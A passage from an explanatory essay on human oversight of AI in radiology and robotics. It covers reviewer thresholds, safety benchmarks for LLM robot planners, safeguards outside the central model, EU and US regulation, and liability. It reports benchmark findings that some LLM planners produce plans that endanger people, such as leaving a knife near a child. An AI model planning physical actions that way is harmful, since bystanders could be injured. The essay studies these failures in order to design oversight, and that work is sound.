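In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists given step-by-step explanations departed from wrong diagnoses about 70% of the time and from right ones 6–9% of the time. With *d* = 0.7 and *h* = 0.08, the clinic's threshold rises from 2% to about 13%. If its reviewers changed only 1% of right answers to wrong ones, the threshold would be about 4%. The 13% figure is probably too low, since a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. A clinic that sets its threshold without measuring its reviewers may therefore send them many cases that they will, on balance, make worse.

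The harm from an error also depends on its type. If preventing a missed clot is worth 500 reviews and preventing a false alarm is worth 20, reviewers who catch every error should check a "no clot" answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.2%, and a "clot" answer only when that chance exceeds 5%. The radiologists that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed did roughly the opposite, questioning 16% of the AI's positive findings and 3% of its negative ones, although some of that difference would be expected if the positive findings were wrong more often.

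People should also review a random sample of the cases below the threshold. Otherwise, nobody would notice if a new scanner or software update had raised the error rate in those cases. The symposium report on the 227 radiologists describes a stricter division of labour proposed by co-investigator Pranav Rajpurkar. The AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they were unsure.

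### Robots and calls that can't be undone

A doctor can correct a draft report before anyone acts on it, but a robot may cut, spill or strike something before anyone can step in. If preventing one such error is worth 5,000 human reviews, the model should act without review only when the chance of error is below 0.02%. To show that a type of movement fails less often than that, a team would need about 15,000 trials without a failure, under the conditions in which the robot will be used. For rare and serious harm, estimating the chance of error is therefore not a practical way to decide when the model may act, and the system needs limits that don't depend on the model's judgement.

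Skill at planning does not replace human oversight. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks with hidden dangers. In one task, the instruction is to put down a knife, and a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table follows the instruction, but only a plan that puts it in a closed drawer is safe. The models had to infer the danger from the description, and a program checked each plan against fixed rules.

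On the 1,044 hardest tasks, the best planner, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but 28.7% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 planned almost equally well, and 81.4% of its workable plans were safe. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning, the figure was 56.7%. The researchers found that the share of tasks a model completes safely is close to a simple product:

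safe completion ≈ planning ability × danger avoidance

Among open models, a tenfold increase in size raised planning ability by about 27 points and danger avoidance by less than five. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. Newer models are now in use and may do better. The dangers also include breaches of privacy and manners, such as interrupting a church service, so not every "dangerous" plan would injure someone. But a team that tests only whether its robot finishes the job will learn little about whether the robot does it safely.

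A safe plan may still lead to an unsafe movement. In *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial robots and found that the model that turns plans into movements can change the meaning of the planner's output. Because approving the planner's sentence does not mean approving the motion, the approval screen should show the exact command, object and path that the robot will execute.

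Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes two safeguards outside the central model. The lowest control layer keeps the robot stable and enforces its physical limits in real time, without waiting for the model's output. A separate monitor watches the user, the robot and its surroundings, and can slow or stop the motion under preset rules if a person steps into the work area. The paper allows this monitor to be a small VLM, but a simple distance sensor wouldn't share the central model's mistakes and would be easier to test.

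A robot may still be moving after a request to cancel a movement, so the software must confirm that the robot has stopped and is in a suitable holding position before sending a new command. The software must also check the physical result. In one of the paper's examples, a grasping tool reports success while the camera shows the cup still on the shelf.

Fixed limits work for speed, force and distance, but they can't deal with dangers that depend on meaning. A robot can put a knife on a table slowly, gently and well within its permitted area. A developer can reduce such risks by narrowing the tool, for example by giving the robot a "put away knife" command that always ends in a closed drawer. For other calls, the amount of control can follow from whether anyone can undo the result:

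| Type of call | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| Looking or measuring, without movement | Runs freely and leaves a record |
| Movement that is easy to reverse, such as opening a door | Runs within fixed limits, followed by a check of the result |
| Movement that nobody can reverse, such as cutting or pouring | A person approves the exact command, and the fixed limits still apply |
| Protective stop | Works without the central model or a person's approval |

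### What the EU and US rules require

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act classifies diagnostic AI as high-risk and makes continuing human oversight a condition of using it. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system safely, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

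A system that shows only a combined answer would have difficulty meeting those requirements, because nobody can interpret an output without knowing what evidence it is based on. But Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors overseers must catch. A hospital could give a radiologist every power on the list, and the radiologist could still accept nearly every output.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Medical device law applies in the meantime.

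The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device for a stated use. Clearance of a segmenter and a clot detector doesn't cover a central model that turns their outputs into a diagnosis, because that is a new use. When a product combines functions that the FDA reviews with functions that it doesn't, the agency's policy on multiple-function products lets it consider how the unreviewed functions affect the safety of the reviewed ones.

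For software that changes, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* that lists the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits a scheduled retraining of one segmenter, but it fits less well when a central model chooses among tools from several companies, any of which may change its product without telling the others. According to *Beyond autonomy*, such plans also don't address AI that takes clinical actions by itself. In either case, a changed tool still needs the retests described earlier, because permission to make a change doesn't show that the whole system still works.

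### Who answers for a failure

The law is clearest when a defective product injures someone. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and so can anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. Before a hospital connects purchased specialist tools to its own central model, it should find out whether doing so would make it a manufacturer under the directive. Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can likewise take on the duties of a provider.

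Responsibility is much less clear when every part works as specified but the combination fails. Suppose a segmenter outlines a lesion correctly, the central model compares it with the wrong earlier scan, and a doctor approves the report after 20 seconds. The segmenter's maker has a good defence. The supplier of the central model may argue that the hospital chose the tools and wrote the instructions, and the hospital may argue that the doctor had the final say. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* says that the law hasn't settled how to divide responsibility in such cases, and that the AI Act's rules on monitoring and traceability don't resolve the question.

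A doctor who signs a report is normally responsible for it, but the experiments above show that many careful people miss errors of this kind, particularly when the evidence looks sound. If the screen never showed which earlier scan the system had used, the doctor had no fair chance of catching the mistake. Contracts can settle in advance who pays for which failures and who must report a change to a tool, but they can't fully protect a hospital against a patient's claim. A court deciding what went wrong will need the stored calls, the tool versions and a copy of what the doctor saw.
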